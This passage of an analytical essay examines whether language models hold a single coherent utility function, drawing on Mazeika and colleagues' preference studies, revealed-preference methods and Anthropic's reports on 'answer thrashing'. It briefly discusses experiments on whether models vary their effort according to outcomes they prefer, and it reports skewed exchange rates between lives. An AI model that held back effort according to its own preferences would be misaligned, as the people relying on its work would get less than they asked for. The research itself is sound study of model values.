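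Another of the paper's findings fits a single stable goal less well. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and larger sums later followed a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. If a sum is worth its amount divided by (1 + 0.2 × months of delay), then $1,000 now beats $1,100 in a month, which is worth $917. But $1,100 in 13 months beats $1,000 in 12, since they are worth $306 and $294. An agent that always discounted from the present moment would therefore plan to wait for the $1,100, but choose the $1,000 once the 12 months had passed. Mazeika and colleagues always compared money now with money later, so they didn't test whether the model would reverse its choice.

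Critics objected that some models' answers depend heavily on which option comes first, which a utility function over outcomes can't represent. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, and they argue that a model that always picks the first option is expressing indifference in a format that doesn't allow a tie. That interpretation works if the model is indifferent. But suppose a preference adds 1 to the logit difference in favor of *x*, while coming first adds 3 in favor of whichever option is first. The model then picks *x* 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second. The average is 55%, whereas the preference alone would give 73%. Averaging removes the effect of order from the ranking, but it hides an influence three times as strong as the preference.

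The amount of reasoning also affects the values a model appears to have. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's quick answers that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika has said that letting models reason before they answer brings such exchange rates much closer to one to one. If the model has a single goal, its quick answers could be poor estimates of that goal. If it has several values, reasoning might activate a concern for equality that the quick format leaves inactive. Researchers could compare these explanations by varying what the model reasons about while keeping the amount of reasoning the same.

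### From stated preferences to decisions

If a utility function guided everything a model did, the model's preferences should also show when nobody asks about them. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities also apply in other formats, but it leaves many choices unexplained.

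In a more recent set of experiments, seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and the prompt described an outcome that would follow if they won. Their texts were no better when the outcome was one they had said they preferred. Telling the models to try harder did improve the texts, so they had room to do better. Harmful outcomes made the texts worse overall. A model that maximized the fitted utilities should have tried harder for the outcomes it ranked highest, unless it didn't believe the prompt. These results could mean that the preferences are values that become active only when someone asks for a choice. They could also mean that the fitted utilities describe little beyond how models answer such questions.

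In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues try to separate a model's beliefs from its preferences. They ask the model how likely each relevant possibility is and what it would decide, then work out which preferences best explain its decisions. This helps with the problem of uncertainty.

For example, suppose a model recommends a treatment whenever it estimates the probability of an illness at above 15%. If it minimizes expected loss, it must give a missed illness about 5.7 times (0.85/0.15) the weight of an unnecessary treatment. If rewording the question raises this threshold to 40%, the ratio falls to 1.5. A change in beliefs can't explain this, because the threshold is expressed in the model's own probabilities. If the model had only one goal, the ratio should stay the same, provided the rewording doesn't change what the treatment does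 and the model reports its probabilities accurately.

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) suggests using the conditions on rational choice as both tests and training signals for language models. Researchers can generate many artificial choice problems cheaply, which they can't do with human subjects, and they can often measure how badly a model violates a condition as well as whether it does. Andrews also cites earlier work finding that GPT-3.5's spending choices were mostly consistent and that later generations of models departed less from rational choice.

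Training a model to meet the conditions would make them weaker evidence about its original values. A model trained to avoid inconsistent choices might have combined its values into one scale, or it might only have learned to give consistent answers to this kind of question. Andrews points out that consistency isn't enough for good behavior, since a perfectly consistent model could still have terrible beliefs and goals.

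### Going back and forth between two answers

Some models visibly alternate between answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a report on the company's tests of the model, has a section on "answer thrashing" and another on emotion-related features that were active during it. *Answer Thrashing* summarizes a later card's findings on the same behavior in Claude Mythos Preview. In one case, the model kept writing "81.0 mW" although it had identified the answer as 405 or 810 mW, and its output included complaints about writing the wrong number. In another, it tried to write one name in code and repeatedly produced a different one. Answer thrashing happened in an estimated 0.01% of transcripts, and about 70% less often in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6. The model usually recovered, but occasionally it gave up and submitted an empty answer.

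If the model had only one goal and made random errors, we would expect the errors to vary. Returning to the same wrong answer suggests a steady pull toward it, but one goal combined with a strong habit explains this well, as when someone keeps writing last year's date in January. The conflict is more like the one between "Apple" and "Google" than one between work and rest, because nothing in these examples suggests that any part of the model prefers that the wrong number remain.

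If a model alternated between helping with a request and refusing it while its beliefs about the facts stayed the same, that would be a better candidate for a conflict between values. But an agent with one utility function might also waver if the two actions were almost equally good. Researchers could test this by making one action slightly better, which should be enough to break a near tie if the model has a single utility function. A model with two values that could each veto the other's preferred action might keep wavering despite the improvement.
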